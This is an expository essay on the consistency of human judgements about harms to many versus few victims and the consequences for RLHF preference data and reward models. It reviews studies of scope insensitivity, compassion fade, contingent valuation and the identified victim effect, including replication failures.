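# How consistently people judge harms to many against harms to few, and what this does to AI preference data

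## Preference labels about harm and what it means for them to be consistent

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgements. They pay people to record which of a model's answers is better, or how harmful an answer is, and then adjust the model to produce more of what those people favoured. Some of these judgements concern harm to people, such as how bad a piece of dangerous advice is, or which victims an answer puts first when there isn't enough help for everyone. The question is whether such judgements stay consistent when the number of victims, their identity and the severity of the harm change, and what happens when a company merges thousands of judgements into one training signal. Few researchers have varied the number of victims in AI training data itself. Most of the evidence comes from donation experiments, health surveys and ratings of harmful requests,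 and applying a finding from one of these to another takes some guesswork.

### How a judgement becomes training data

A preference label is a human judgement recorded as training data, either a choice between two items or a score for one. The person who gives it is a rater, or "annotator" in many papers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to change a model's behaviour. The standard version comes from a 2022 OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues).

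Their team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the resulting model's answers to each request, which gave between six and 36 pairwise choices per request. The team used the choices from about 33,000 requests to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single number meant to predict which answer people would prefer. Reward models are usually fitted using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers with high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

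That last step can enlarge the effect of small inconsistencies in the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a slight gap between two rewards can move a large share of the model's answers from one response to the other.

Most developers ask for choices rather than scores. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps scores as extra data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reason, that people assign scores inconsistently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) supports this with evidence from judgements of beauty. Raters who compared pairs came closer to the group's ranking than raters who scored single items. The scorers also used the scale very differently, with one giving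 the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time and another 81%. Scores are still common in research on harm, so both kinds of label matter.

### Where a trade-off between victims comes in

Triage means deciding whom to help first when there are too few rescuers or doctors. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a building has collapsed and the only rescue team can reach one of two rooms. In one room, a woman will die without help. In the other, thirty people have broken bones that will heal badly if they wait. One answer recommends sending the team to the woman, and the other recommends sending it to the thirty. A rater who picks the first answer has chosen to prevent a severe harm to one person over a milder harm to thirty, but the label records only the pick. It doesn't show whether the rater would have switched if three hundred people had been injured, or just preferred that answer because it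 was more clearly written.

Scores for single requests contain the same trade-off, but less visibly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests to an AI system on a scale where 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 was one about trafficking children across borders. Suppose one request concerns poisoning a household's well and another a city's reservoir. A rater who gives the well 90 can give the reservoir at most 100, though it may threaten a hundred thousand times as many people. A small gap between two scores on a bounded scale is therefore weak evidence that a rater cares little about how many people are harmed.

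Three features describe the outcomes in both examples: how severe the harm is for each person, how many people suffer it, and whether the victims are identified. Victims are identified when the rater learns about a specific person instead of seeing only a count.

Real labelling rules often don't separate these features. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 166,800 preference comparisons and also grades unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. For physical harm, "moderate" covers both serious injury to one person, including death, and mild discomfort in a group. "Severe" means injury or death on a large scale. Raters also chose the safer of two answers and were told that answers with the same grade could still differ in safety, so their choices may capture some distinctions that the grades miss.

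Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice. None of these questions covered how many people might get hurt. A later OpenAI scale, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), also leaves out the number of people. A reasoning model, rather than a human rater, uses it to grade answers by the severity and likelihood of harm.

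### Five tests of consistency

**More victims of the same harm must never make an outcome better**, provided severity and identification stay fixed. A rater who gives 100 deaths a harm score of 85 and 1,000 deaths a score of 70 fails this requirement. The requirement is weak because a rater can treat 1,000 deaths as barely worse than 100 and still pass. It therefore sets no minimum for scope sensitivity, which is how far a judgement changes when the number of people affected changes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a looser, related check on the PluriHarms scores. They took four pairs of similar requests and judged which request in each pair deserved the higher harm score. In 31 of 392 cases, a rater scored the other request more than 15 points higher.

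**Choices do not form a cycle.** Suppose a rater judges ten people going blind worse than one death, 5,000 broken wrists worse than ten people going blind, and one death worse than 5,000 broken wrists. Each judgement has some appeal on its own, but together they leave no outcome that the rater considers least bad. No reward model can reproduce all three judgements, because it gives each outcome one score, and each score would have to be higher than the next all the way around the cycle. Only pairwise choices can reveal a cycle, because separate scores for each outcome always fall into an order. Lambert lists freedom from cycles (transitivity) among the conditions that justify representing preferences by a single number, and thinks that essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF, though this is a lecturer's summary rather than a measurement.

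**Trade-off rates multiply.** A person trade-off is a question asking how many people with a milder harm count the same as a given number with a worse one. Write k(A, B) for the number of people with harm B who count the same as one person with harm A. Ratio consistency requires that

k(A, C) = k(A, B) × k(B, C).

If a rater judges one death to be as bad as ten cases of blindness, and one case of blindness to be as bad as ten broken legs, then consistency requires judging one death to be as bad as a hundred broken legs. The rater is inconsistent if they answer "thirty" or "a thousand" when asked directly how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

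A rater can fail this test without being confused. If a rater judges the badness of an outcome as a severity weight multiplied by the square root of the number of victims, n, the rater's rates multiply correctly. A second rater might use the base-2 logarithm of 1 + n instead of the square root, and give the three harms weights of 4, 2 and 1. Then k(A, B) and k(B, C) are both 3, but k(A, C) is 15 instead of 9. This rater can still rank every possible outcome without a cycle. The test also requires the rate between two harms to hold at every scale, so three answers alone cannot show whether a rater who fails is confused or just has a different rule for how badness grows with the number of victims.

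**Consistent labels do not depend on the question format.** Scoring items one at a time should rank them the same way as comparing them side by side, and an equivalent wording or a reversed order of presentation should not change the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and direct choices for the same answers to everyday instructions. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of the human comparisons. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because two equal scores count as a mismatch whenever the direct choice favoured one side. Wording can affect harm scores too. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored two requests differently, though they treat the requests as equivalent. The rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to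 raise its power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. A layperson might have read the second request as ordinary engineering, in which case the difference would reflect a misunderstanding more than an unstable value.

Preference labels can be consistent in the sense that the same rater gives the same answer later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions that each included the same six cases twice. On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. Tossing a coin each time would give a rate of roughly 34–38%. Because these survey cases compared one patient with one other, they show how steady such choices are but not how people respond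 to larger numbers.

A changed answer can also be an improvement. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which two people, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. Labels collected before they were asked would have reflected less thought.

Developers could run few of these checks on their existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they include similar or identical items rated by the same person, which is rare in more widely used collections. The checks on numbers and rates also need items that differ only in how many people suffer or how badly.

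### Contradiction, disagreement and unequal weights

People often call all three of these "noisy labels", though they have different causes and call for different remedies.

Suppose Ana says that one death is as bad as 10 cases of blindness. An hour later, she compares one death with 40 cases of blindness and calls the death worse. She has contradicted herself, because by her earlier rate the 40 cases are four times as bad as the death. Ghafouri and colleagues report a starker case from PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, in which one rater gave identical exchanges of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, meaning that the rater had no view about the greeting and produced a number because the task required one.

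Ben also puts the rate at 10, while Carla puts it at 100. When both compare 40 cases of blindness with one death, Ben calls the blindness worse and Carla calls the death worse. Their labels conflict, but each person is consistent. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the word "variation" for plausible differences like this, because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold. Some variation comes only from how people use a scale. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm scores ran from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Ben and Carla might also have understood the question differently, and testing each one's consistency would not reveal this.

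Agreement rates, the usual measure of label quality, cannot distinguish Ana's problem from Ben and Carla's. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If 84% of raters firmly favour one answer on every pair and 16% firmly favour the other, two raters drawn at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They will also agree 73% of the time if all raters share one view but choose the other answer by mistake 16% of the time. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

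Dev is consistent even though he doesn't count every life equally. In kidney cases he gives a patient one point for each year of life the transplant would add and five for each dependent child. He applies this rule every time, so he prefers a patient with 12 years to gain and two children (22 points) to a childless patient with 20 years to gain (20 points). Dev could also be the square-root rater described above. For him 100 deaths are ten times as bad as one, so each death among the hundred counts a tenth as much as a death alone. Psychologists call this pattern psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value each life less as the number of lives at risk grows. A person can show it and still pass all five tests. Consistency doesn't settle whether Dev is making a moral mistake.

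Identified victims are hard to place in these categories. Suppose Dev has seen one child's name and photograph, and he gives that child three times the weight of an anonymous child. If being identified counts as a feature of the outcome, he is weighting lives unequally but coherently. If the name and photograph are only another way to describe the same child, his answer depends on the format of the question and he fails that test. The data look the same in both cases, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes to a description should matter.

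### Two meanings of "aggregation"

The word "aggregation" is also confusing, because philosophers and machine-learning researchers use it for different operations. Philosophers use it to mean adding up harms to different people in order to compare outcomes. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, asks whether many small harms can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues that enough people permanently confined to bed outweigh one death, but that no number of very minor harms does. A rater who follows Voorhoeve will, on principle, add up harms in some comparisons but not in others.

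Combining labels merges several raters' judgements into one training signal. Suppose three raters compare one death with a million mild headaches. Two refuse to add up the headaches and call the death worse, while the third adds them up and calls the headaches worse. A majority vote produces the label "the death is worse" without adding up any headaches. If two of the three raters had added them up, the same vote would have produced the opposite label. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that combining people's expressed preferences need not track total welfare.

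Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward model to raters who truly disagree is a way of combining their labels, whether or not the developer sees it that way. Standard practice treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so it treats Ana's slip and Carla's settled view the same way.

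## How the judged value of lives changes with their number

A value function describes how much it matters to save a given number of lives. The simplest is linear, so saving n lives matters n times as much as saving one. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) derive this function from the principle that all lives have equal value. They also describe a version in which each further death matters more than the last once deaths threaten the survival of a whole group.

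Many people's judgements seem to follow a concave function instead, in which each extra life adds value, but less than the one before. The square-root rule from the previous section is an example. Psychologists often write the general form as n to the power b, where n is the number of lives and b is between 0 and 1. A smaller b gives a flatter curve. Concern could also rise to a peak and then fall, so that a very large disaster matters less to people than a moderate one. For example, √n ÷ (1 + n/100) peaks at 100 lives.

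| Value function | 1 life | 100 lives | 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Concave: √n | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Peaked: √n ÷ (1 + n/100), rounded | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Under the peaked rule, saving all 10,000 people matters no more than saving one. Dickert and colleagues also discuss a function that falls from the first life onwards, but it was meant to describe how strongly people feel rather than what they think lives are worth.

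A choice between saving 100 people and saving 10,000 can't distinguish a rater who values lives in proportion to their number from one who values them by the square root of their number, because both will save the 10,000. The difference appears only when raters give scores or trade lives against something else, such as money or the severity of another harm. A peaked function is easier to detect because it leads a rater to save the 100, which violates the requirement that more victims of the same harm never make an outcome better.

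### Why grouping changes the total

Suppose a health ministry applies the square-root rule separately to each decision. Saving one life in each of a hundred decisions has a total value of 100, while saving a hundred lives in a single decision has a value of 10. If the ministry pays up to £1 million per unit of value, it will spend up to £100 million to rescue a hundred hikers who get lost on different days, but only £10 million to rescue a hundred passengers from one sinking ferry. It will spend up to £20 million to rescue just twenty of the hikers, twice its limit for all the ferry passengers.

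A rater can pass all five consistency tests and still have this problem, because none of the tests involves adding up values across separate decisions. The ministry could avoid it by keeping a running total. The first rescue would then add 1, the second 0.41 and the hundredth 0.05, and the sum would be 10 however the rescues were grouped. But then the value of finding a lost hiker would depend on how many people the ministry had already saved, and somebody would have to decide when to restart the count. People who label AI answers see one item after another and keep no such total, so they probably start from zero with each item.

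The curve can also change with the units. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which people judged how large the death tolls of wars seemed. The judgements fitted a curve in which perceived size grew as the number of deaths to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the power rose to 0.99, making the relationship almost linear.

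### What people would pay to save birds

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to put a price on environmental damage. Contingent valuation surveys ask people how much they would pay for a benefit that nobody sells, such as cleaner water or the survival of wildlife. If the answers barely change with the size of the benefit, they are a poor measure of its value.

In the best-known test, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Under a square-root rule, the answer for 200,000 birds would have been ten times the answer for 2,000. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) cites the study as evidence that concern soon levels off as the number of victims grows.

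Defenders of these surveys blamed the design. The researchers recruited people in shopping malls and asked them to name a sum, which is harder than accepting or refusing a stated price. The questionnaire also described the three death tolls as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. This last objection seems the most serious, because anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small losses of nearly the same size, even though the death tolls differed.

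Money was also at stake, because the surveys could be used in court cases about environmental damage. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of such tests, lists Desvousges and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman among the experts who testified for oil and chemical companies before a panel convened by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The OECD recounts that the panel nevertheless concluded that surveys which followed its recommendations could be reliable enough for court. Researchers then argued about how much responses must change with scope to be adequate. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still disputing this with Desvousges and two co-authors in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), more than twenty years after the bird study. People in a survey can be willing to pay significantly more to save more birds, even if the amount is far from proportional to the number of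 birds.

### The same number of lives in a larger crisis

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues took a different approach. They kept the number of lives saved fixed and varied how many people were in danger.

In their first study, 54 students compared government programmes two at a time. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a programme to improve roads or employment in their own imaginary country, rather than with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the programme in the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the larger camp −0.20. When the researchers asked directly at the end, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the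 larger one.

In the second study, 162 students rated refugee camps one at a time. A plane carrying water-purification equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of them. On average, the students rated the plane's benefit 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it 93% of the time for small camps and 59% of the time for large ones. The researchers excluded the 17% of students who believed the plane would save more people in a small camp, since that belief would justify preferring small camps. They kept the 23% who believed it would save more in a large camp, which should have reduced the difference.

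A concave function, such as the square root, predicts this pattern if people apply it to the total number of deaths. If everyone in each camp in the first study would die without the programme, saving 4,500 refugees reduces deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 in the small camp and from 250,000 to 245,500 in the large one. The square root of the number of deaths then falls by 24 in the small camp but only 4.5 in the large one. A rule based on proportions predicts the same pattern, because the programme saves 41% of the small camp and 2% of the large one.

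One result in the second study fits the curve better than a pure proportion rule. Students rated the plane slightly higher in camps where other countries had already met much of the need (5.73 against 5.27), even though it helped the same share of people. The curve would predict this because fewer people in those camps would remain without water, and a concave function is steepest near zero. But students might simply like finishing a job, and the amount of need already met did not significantly affect whether they would send the plane.

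In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve the $10 million a medical institute wanted for it. About 65% of them required more lives when the disease killed more people. In this group, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, converts these answers to $1,111 per life saved from the less deadly disease and $100 per life saved from the deadlier one. Another 28% of the students gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100 lives. When the same students later ranked three treatments with all the figures on one page, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

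Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies in five data collections with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both repeats of the second study found numbing again. Measured as the share of otherwise unexplained variation that camp size accounts for, the effect was 0.62 in one repeat and 0.24 in the other, against 0.55 in the original. All three repeats of the first study found the opposite of the original result. People preferred the programme that saved a smaller proportion of those at risk, which Ziano and colleagues call sensitization. They suggest several possible reasons, including the comparison procedure, political ideology and how strongly people put their own country first.

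Three large studies should outweigh one with 54 students, so the evidence supports numbing when people rate crises one at a time, but not when they compare each crisis with an unrelated programme. These ratings of single crises resemble the harm scores in some AI datasets, but most preference labels are choices between two options. The main tasks in these two studies never asked people to choose between two groups of victims, and none of the experiments involved AI outputs, so we can only guess how far either result applies to preference labels.

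### When more victims get less help

In the studies above, extra people at risk made a rescue seem less valuable. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that people give less help in total when there are more victims. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual help. Many experiments in this field compare a single child with a small group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of number from the effect of seeing one particular person.

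Evidence from real donations on the fundraising site GoFundMe points the other way. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) examined nearly 30,000 campaigns, which raised about $3,500 on average. Each additional person in a campaign's main photo was associated with about 1% more donations and $25 more in total. Giving peaked at six people and then declined. An earlier version, *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023), covered 64,024 campaigns in four countries. None of its 256 main estimates showed a significant fall in donations as the number of people rose, though many showed no significant effect.

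This contradicts compassion fade as a general rule about giving, but it is a weaker test of the laboratory finding. Software counted the people in each photo, and the money may help a different number. For example, a photo of a whole family can accompany an appeal for one sick child. Visitors to the site also see many campaigns at once, whereas the meta-analysis excluded experiments that showed people appeals with different numbers of victims together. Finally, Meier adjusted for each campaign's category and description, but photos with more people may come from families with more friends to ask, and an extra $25 is small enough for that difference to matter.

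The peak at six gives some support to a function that rises and then falls, although the drop at twenty might only mean that a photo of twenty people is a worse photo. Donors may also be responding to a number other than how many people need help. *Number of disaster-related deaths drives donations, study says*, a summary from the Rotterdam School of Management, reports that donations after disasters follow the number of deaths more than the number of people affected. Donations can only help survivors, so a disaster with few deaths and many homeless survivors may attract too little money.

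### Why people might respond this way

**Limits of feeling.** Slovic compares emotions to sight and hearing, which detect very small signals but don't respond in proportion as the signals get stronger. People also pay less close attention to each of two victims than to one, so the feeling may weaken as soon as there is a second victim. If this is right, concern should flatten or fall as the number of victims grows, whether or not anyone asks for help. But the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues found no significant effect of group size on empathic concern, which doesn't fit this account well. It did find that people expected to feel less good about helping larger groups and thought their help would make less difference.

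Cameron and Payne argued in 2011 that people hold back their feelings for large groups because they expect helping them to be costly. In an experiment with 120 people, participants felt more compassion for one child than for eight only if they knew they would have to say how much they would donate. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 people in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022). Their participants felt more compassion for the eight children, whether or not they expected the donation question.

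This result is inconclusive because the instructions barely controlled what people expected. A third of those who knew about the donation question said they had not expected a request for money, while more than half of the others said they had. But when Hagman and colleagues regrouped participants by what they said they had expected, compassion was still higher for the eight. The result doesn't support the limits-of-feeling account either, and Slovic, that account's best-known advocate, co-wrote the paper.

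Olivola and Sagara propose that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Suppose someone remembers ten fatal events, with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 12, 90 and 3,000 deaths. An event with ten deaths is worse than seven of these, while an event with one death is worse than none, so the difference feels large. Events with 1,000 and 2,000 deaths are both worse than nine of the ten, so they feel about equally bad. The curve is concave because small death tolls are much more common than large ones, an explanation that doesn't require any failure of emotion. In an article for the British Academy, Olivola predicts that people in a country unused to mass deaths, such as Britain, would find a medium-sized disaster more shocking than would people who often hear of worse ones. On this account, raters from different countries could give the same event different harm scores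 even if they hold the same values.

**Concern for proportions.** Saving 80% of a group is easy to recognize as good, but saving 80 people is hard to evaluate without more information. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 students in Vienna graphs of different value functions, and most said that donations should follow the linear one, which values each life equally. The students then chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed 105 of 247. Most chose the first, departing from the rule they had just endorsed, though the study was small and a difference of three lives is easy to overlook.

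The proportion of a population that can be helped doesn't affect everyone's judgments equally. Markowitz and colleagues asked 181 students about helping wood storks after a hurricane. The number of new breeding platforms was fixed, but the population was either 1,100 or 25,000 birds. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists offered an average of $14.46 for the smaller population and $9.49 for the larger, while environmentalists offered $18.08 and $19.00. The difference in how the two groups responded to population size was statistically significant for willingness to volunteer but not for donations.

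More than one of these explanations is probably right. In the threshold study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 10% of students demanded the same proportion of lives for each disease, 28% demanded the same number, and 55% gave answers in between, so a single curve fitted to all their answers would describe few of the students well.

### Brain responses to lives at risk

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for these curves in brain activity. They scanned 25 people while they read 200 short headlines about real dangers, in Britain or abroad, that threatened anywhere from one person to tens of thousands. Two seconds after each headline, participants learned whether the people had lived or died. Other trials put lottery credits at risk instead of lives.

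Activity in several brain regions rose with the number of credits at stake. As the number of British lives at stake rose, activity fell in many regions and increased in none. For people abroad, activity in several regions was low for one person, higher for groups of 2 to 500, and low again for larger groups. This looks like the peaked function, but the researchers tested for that shape after seeing it in their plots, so confirming it would require a new sample.

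The same participants imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £14,900 to save five and £23,100 to save 32. Spending rose with the number of lives, but much more slowly than a square-root rule would predict. Under that rule, they would have given more than twice as much to save five people as to save one. The spending limit can't explain the slow rise, since only two or three participants reached it at these numbers. However, some may have been guessing what a flood project costs rather than judging how much the lives were worth.

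In the same people, brain responses and spending changed differently as the number of victims grew. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that weaker neural responses may lower the amount people give per victim, while other parts of the decision keep the total rising. The study can't test this, because participants made no spending decisions in the scanner, and 25 people are too few to show whether those with the steepest neural decline also gave the least. Lower activity also doesn't show that people cared less. After the scan, participants rated headlines about larger numbers of people as more negative. In three regions linked to feeling other people's pain, the extra response to deaths over survivals also grew with the number of victims.

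## One identified person against many unidentified ones

The experiments on numbing mostly varied the number of anonymous people in danger. A single person can also differ from a crowd because we know who she is. The economist Thomas Schelling (1968) drew this contrast in his essay on what preventing a death is worth, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*: "There is a distinction between an individual life and a statistical life." His example of the first was a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He expected strangers to flood the post office with coins for her. He thought few would react to news that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die. Those patients are statistical lives because an official can estimate how many will die but not which ones.

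The identified victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, described person than to unidentified or statistical victims. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from real or imagined donations, and none of the experiments below involved AI outputs. Early experiments found large effects, but later, larger ones have mostly failed to find the effect. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a study of language models, still calls it "one of the most robust findings" in moral psychology.

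### What makes a victim "identified"

Schelling's girl differs from the future hospital patients in at least four ways. It is already determined who she is, because she is ill now, while some of the patients who will die may not be ill yet. She is described, if only by her age and hair colour, and a charity would add a name and a photograph. She is one person rather than many. She is also the only person at risk in her story, so paying for the operation helps 100% of the victims, while the sales tax would save a tiny share of all patients.

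An experiment that compares a photographed child with a statistic about millions of people changes all four factors at once. If donors give more to the child, nobody can tell which difference they responded to. This makes the result hard to apply to preference labels, because a request to a chatbot might name a victim without showing a face, or mention one victim without describing them.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, were the first to try to test the possible causes separately. They considered how vivid the victim is, whether the harm is certain or only probable, whether people judge it before or after it happens, and what share of the group at risk can be saved. They found strong support only for the share. This fits the refugee-camp ratings in the previous section, where students rated the same aid more highly in smaller camps. But Jenni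 and Loewenstein's participants judged several victims in close succession, which may have weakened the effect of vivid details about any one of them.

### A family chosen from a list

Describing a victim also gives donors information. If people give more to a girl called Jessica, they may just like helping young girls. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by varying only whether the victim had already been picked, either by chance or by a charity. They told donors nothing about who the victim was.

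In their laboratory game, every student started with $10, and half of them then drew a card that took the money away. Each student who kept the $10 could give part of it to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just after. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterward. In the first group, 46% gave at least half their money, compared with 19% in the second, though about as many in each group gave nothing.

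The second experiment took place in airports and shopping centres around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. It described four families on the waiting list without naming them. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, though the letter didn't reveal which, and in the other it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, and 70% gave something in the first case compared with 57% in the second.

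Both letters offered the same outcome, a house for whichever of the four families needed it most. A donor who gives more in one case is therefore responding to something other than who benefits or how many people do. That seems to violate the requirement that judgements not depend on the question format, unless one thinks, as some philosophers do, that people whose identity is already determined have a stronger claim to help.

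The evidence is fairly weak. The difference in the field experiment barely reached statistical significance. In the laboratory, the researchers assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, but their test treated every giver as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Teaching people about the effect

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) asked in *Sympathy and callousness* whether people who learn about the effect become more consistent. In each of four studies on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania, people earned $5 for filling in questionnaires and could then donate some of it to Save the Children.

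In the first study, half of the 121 participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. The other half read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. Before the appeal, half of each group read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

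| Average gift | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson removed most of the difference by halving gifts to Rokia, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed. The average donation across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

The researchers wondered whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint that they were about to give Rokia too much. In a second study, all 99 participants read a lesson, but half read that people react "more" to individuals and half that they react "less" to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. The third study had no lesson. People who saw Rokia's appeal gave $2.38, those who saw the statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In the fourth study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions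 about their feelings, but the warm-up task didn't change gifts in response to the statistics.

Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for a statistic. Their evidence is weaker for feelings than for donations. In the first study, participants' reported feelings did not differ significantly between the appeals. Feelings did predict donations more closely among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

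They also point out that nobody knows the right amount to give a hungry child, so the experiment can't show that people gave Rokia too much or the millions too little, only that the two don't match. The same problem applies to any attempt to correct labels. If a developer taught its raters about the identified victim effect and they responded as these donors did, harm scores for described victims would fall to match the scores for unidentified victims, but all the scores might then be too low.

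### One child or eight

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Rokia was both described and the only victim presented. *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) varied these two features separately. Kogut and Ritov told students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless a hospital raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same in both cases. Raising it would save every child in the story and falling short would save none, so the share of victims saved did not differ between one child and eight.

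In the first study, 247 students said how much they would give. For a single child, they offered an average of 47 shekels when they had no details, 26 when they knew the child's age, 73 when they also knew the name, and 84 when they also saw a photograph. For a group of eight, the average stayed between 43 and 47 shekels whatever the students knew. Identification therefore seemed to matter only for a single child, and students offered about twice as much for one fully identified child as for the group of eight.

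Kogut and Ritov suggest that people see an individual as a coherent whole and think harder about them, but don't form a picture of any one person when given details about eight at once. Distress followed the same pattern in their second study, which had 112 students. On a seven-point scale, those who read about one identified child averaged 5.3, while the other three groups averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ significantly among the groups.

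In a third study, which used real money, researchers paid 78 students ten shekels each. The students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. All the children were identified, so the study supports the claim that people give more to one child than to a group, but it doesn't test the effect of a name and a face.

The groups were small, with about 30 students each in the first study, and the amounts varied a lot. The average dropped from 47 shekels to 26 when students learned the child's age, which is hard to explain psychologically. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives an idea of how far these averages can move by chance.

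### What larger studies found

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 effects and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In a typical experiment, where donors can give up to $5 and their gifts have a standard deviation of $2, that means the identified victim gets about 20 cents more. In the first study by Small and colleagues, donors gave $1.66 more after reading about Rokia than after reading the statistics.

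Even 20 cents may be too high. Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies tends to exaggerate the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies and found moderate evidence of this bias. After adjusting for it, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, or less than one cent in the same example. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Their estimate averages over several statistical models, including some that assume no effect, which pulls it towards zero. But the largest studies in the collection also found correlations close to zero without any adjustment. One study with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

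Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*. The paper's entry in FORRT's online index of replications lists this as the only attempt and records it as a failure, with identification explaining an estimated 0.0% of the variation in responses (upper bound about 0.3%).

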